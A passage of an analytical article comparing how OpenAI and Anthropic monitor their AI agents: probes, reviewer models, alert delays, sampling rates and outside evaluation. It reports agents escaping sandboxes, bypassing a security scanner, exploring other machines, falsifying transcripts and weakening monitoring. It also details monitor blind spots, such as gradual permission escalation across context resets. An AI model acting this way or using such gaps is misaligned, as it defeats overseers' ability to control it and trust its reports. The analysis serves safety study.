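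OpenAI skips the probes and sends work straight to the reviewer for frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which train the most capable models, and for internal use of Codex, its programming agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes raise too many false alarms on this work or that OpenAI wants to keep them confidential. Either way, OpenAI runs slow review without a fast filter on some of its most sensitive work. This shows that a company willing to pay for the computation can do without the probes, but not that the probes failed there.

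### A live catch and a replay

In September, a model in training used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The team could investigate while the training run continued, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

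This is the best evidence that the monitors work, because they caught a real problem as it happened. If training runs already skipped the probes in September, then the slower layers caught it, not the probes. It is also only one case, and a monitor that detects just 5% of incidents could have caught it by luck. OpenAI can't count the incidents that nobody noticed.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from July with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

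Detecting a known incident in a replay is weaker evidence than detecting a new one as it happens. OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying this incident, so they may work better on it than on the next one. Dubey's deterministic checks had the same advantage on the runs he had read before writing them. In a replay, the agents also can't change their behaviour in response to the monitors, and nobody has to notice the alert, believe it and act in time. Diario TI points out that OpenAI has published no independent validation of the replay and no detection rates.

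The replay also gives little evidence of whether the expansion helped. In its earlier report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had by then would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. If that is right, turning on the older system would have given a similar warning.

The incident may not have tested the probes. Henry also quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped investigate the incident, as saying OpenAI's researchers had no access to the main model involved. Unless OpenAI had saved the model's internal states or later regained access to the model, only the monitoring layers that read text could be used.

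The longest record comes from an earlier system, described by OpenAI in March, that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review tens of millions of runs by internal programming agents over five months. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 20,000 runs, few enough for people to read. But a low alert rate doesn't show that agents rarely misbehaved, because a monitor that misses most misbehaviour would also raise few alerts.

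### Minutes against seconds

An alert after 30 minutes was early enough in the replay because the agents had taken more than a day to get from their sandbox to Hugging Face. Many agents could do harm much sooner. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 108 actions in the 18 minutes that passed in September before a person looked, and 180 in 30 minutes. If one of its first few actions deleted a database, both alerts would come too late.

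The reviewer's schedule adds to the delay. For frontier training and internal Codex use, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

People may take longer still to respond. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for alerts from frontier training. Alerts from other work can page people only during working hours, and those from internal Codex use don't page anyone. The July incident happened in an evaluation, so under these rules the same alert might have waited until working hours. If agents left their sandbox at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody saw the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours, about twice the warning time in the replay.

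An automatic pause would avoid this wait. Some critical alerts already trigger one, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. AESOP, the drone system, had no such fallback for a late answer. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review flagged cases from customers' agents. Where the software supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and companies can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

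During training, OpenAI avoids making agents wait for review. Its monitors run alongside the training, and when they flag a run, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the run in the training data. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct, which OpenAI says it has observed. Leaving the reward unchanged helps keep the reasoning informative for reviewers. But because agents don't wait for review, their actions can take effect before anyone has judged them.

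Fixed barriers therefore have to prevent the fastest harms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring, and Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes de* (2026) reports that OpenAI has decided to isolate the training of its most advanced models from the internet. A barrier that holds works no matter how fast the agent acts. The July and September incidents both began when a barrier failed, so OpenAI still needs monitors to detect escapes.

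### Judging whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours, days or weeks. OpenAI had asked an internal model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, so an alarm after the upload could not have undone its effects.

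In another case, the model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It wrote in its reasoning that it meant to get around the scanner, so a reviewer reading the whole run could have seen this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the entire run for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

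When OpenAI reran a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. It gives no numbers, and the comparison is inexact because the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions again. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated severity by what actually happened, a dangerous action that failed could be rated low.

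Slow, undramatic escalation is probably the hardest case for these systems. Dubey's monitors missed gradual drift. A reviewer model has an advantage because it can compare the agent's actions with the user's request instead of with the agent's recent behaviour. But the reviewer in OpenAI's October system reads only the agent's recent context. The investigating agent can read the full history, but it starts only after the reviewer flags something.

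Suppose an agent fills its context six times during a long task and gains one extra permission each time, always for a plausible reason. Each review might cover only one of the six permissions and let it pass as reasonable, so the investigator would never see them together. Reviewing some full histories at random, as OpenAI does with unflagged traffic at the probe stage, could catch this.

### Anthropic's review after the fact

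Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as Diario TI summarises it, describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the work is done. OpenAI's March system also worked this way, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). Such a review can't stop harm within the session, but it can lead to a fix before the next one. It may also help with harms that build up over many sessions, such as an agent quietly undermining a research project.

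Incomplete coverage further limits what monitoring can catch. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors operate, but gives no percentages. It reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, including the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation. If a problem appears in 45 independent transcripts, a 0.2% sample has about a 9% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 90% at OpenAI's rate of 5%.

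Anthropic's monitors are also weaker models than the ones they watch. METR, which examined the report in October, criticised the slow human review. It concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards. With more capable models and the same monitoring, there would be less reason to think the risk was low.

### What the reviewers can read

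Both companies depend heavily on transcripts, which agents can influence. Henry cites METR's finding that the agents in the July incident had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. The network logs in OpenAI's layer 3 help because they provide evidence from outside the transcript. Agents have also sometimes weakened or switched off the monitoring itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

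Written reasoning is becoming less dependable too. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI warns that similar declines in monitorability in future models would probably leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misalignment, according to a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. It is investigating alternatives, including methods that read a model's activations. Activation probes could then become important for finding evidence missing from the written reasoning, as well as for saving computation.

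Monitors would still need testing on behaviour their developers had not anticipated. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, how well the company's measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations is a "central research question". Tests can also mislead because models may recognise them. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

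Outside evaluators may provide better evidence. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its safeguards and monitoring. If they plant new problems in ordinary traffic and publish how many each layer catches and how quickly, outsiders will be able to compare the probes with the slower reviewers for the first time.
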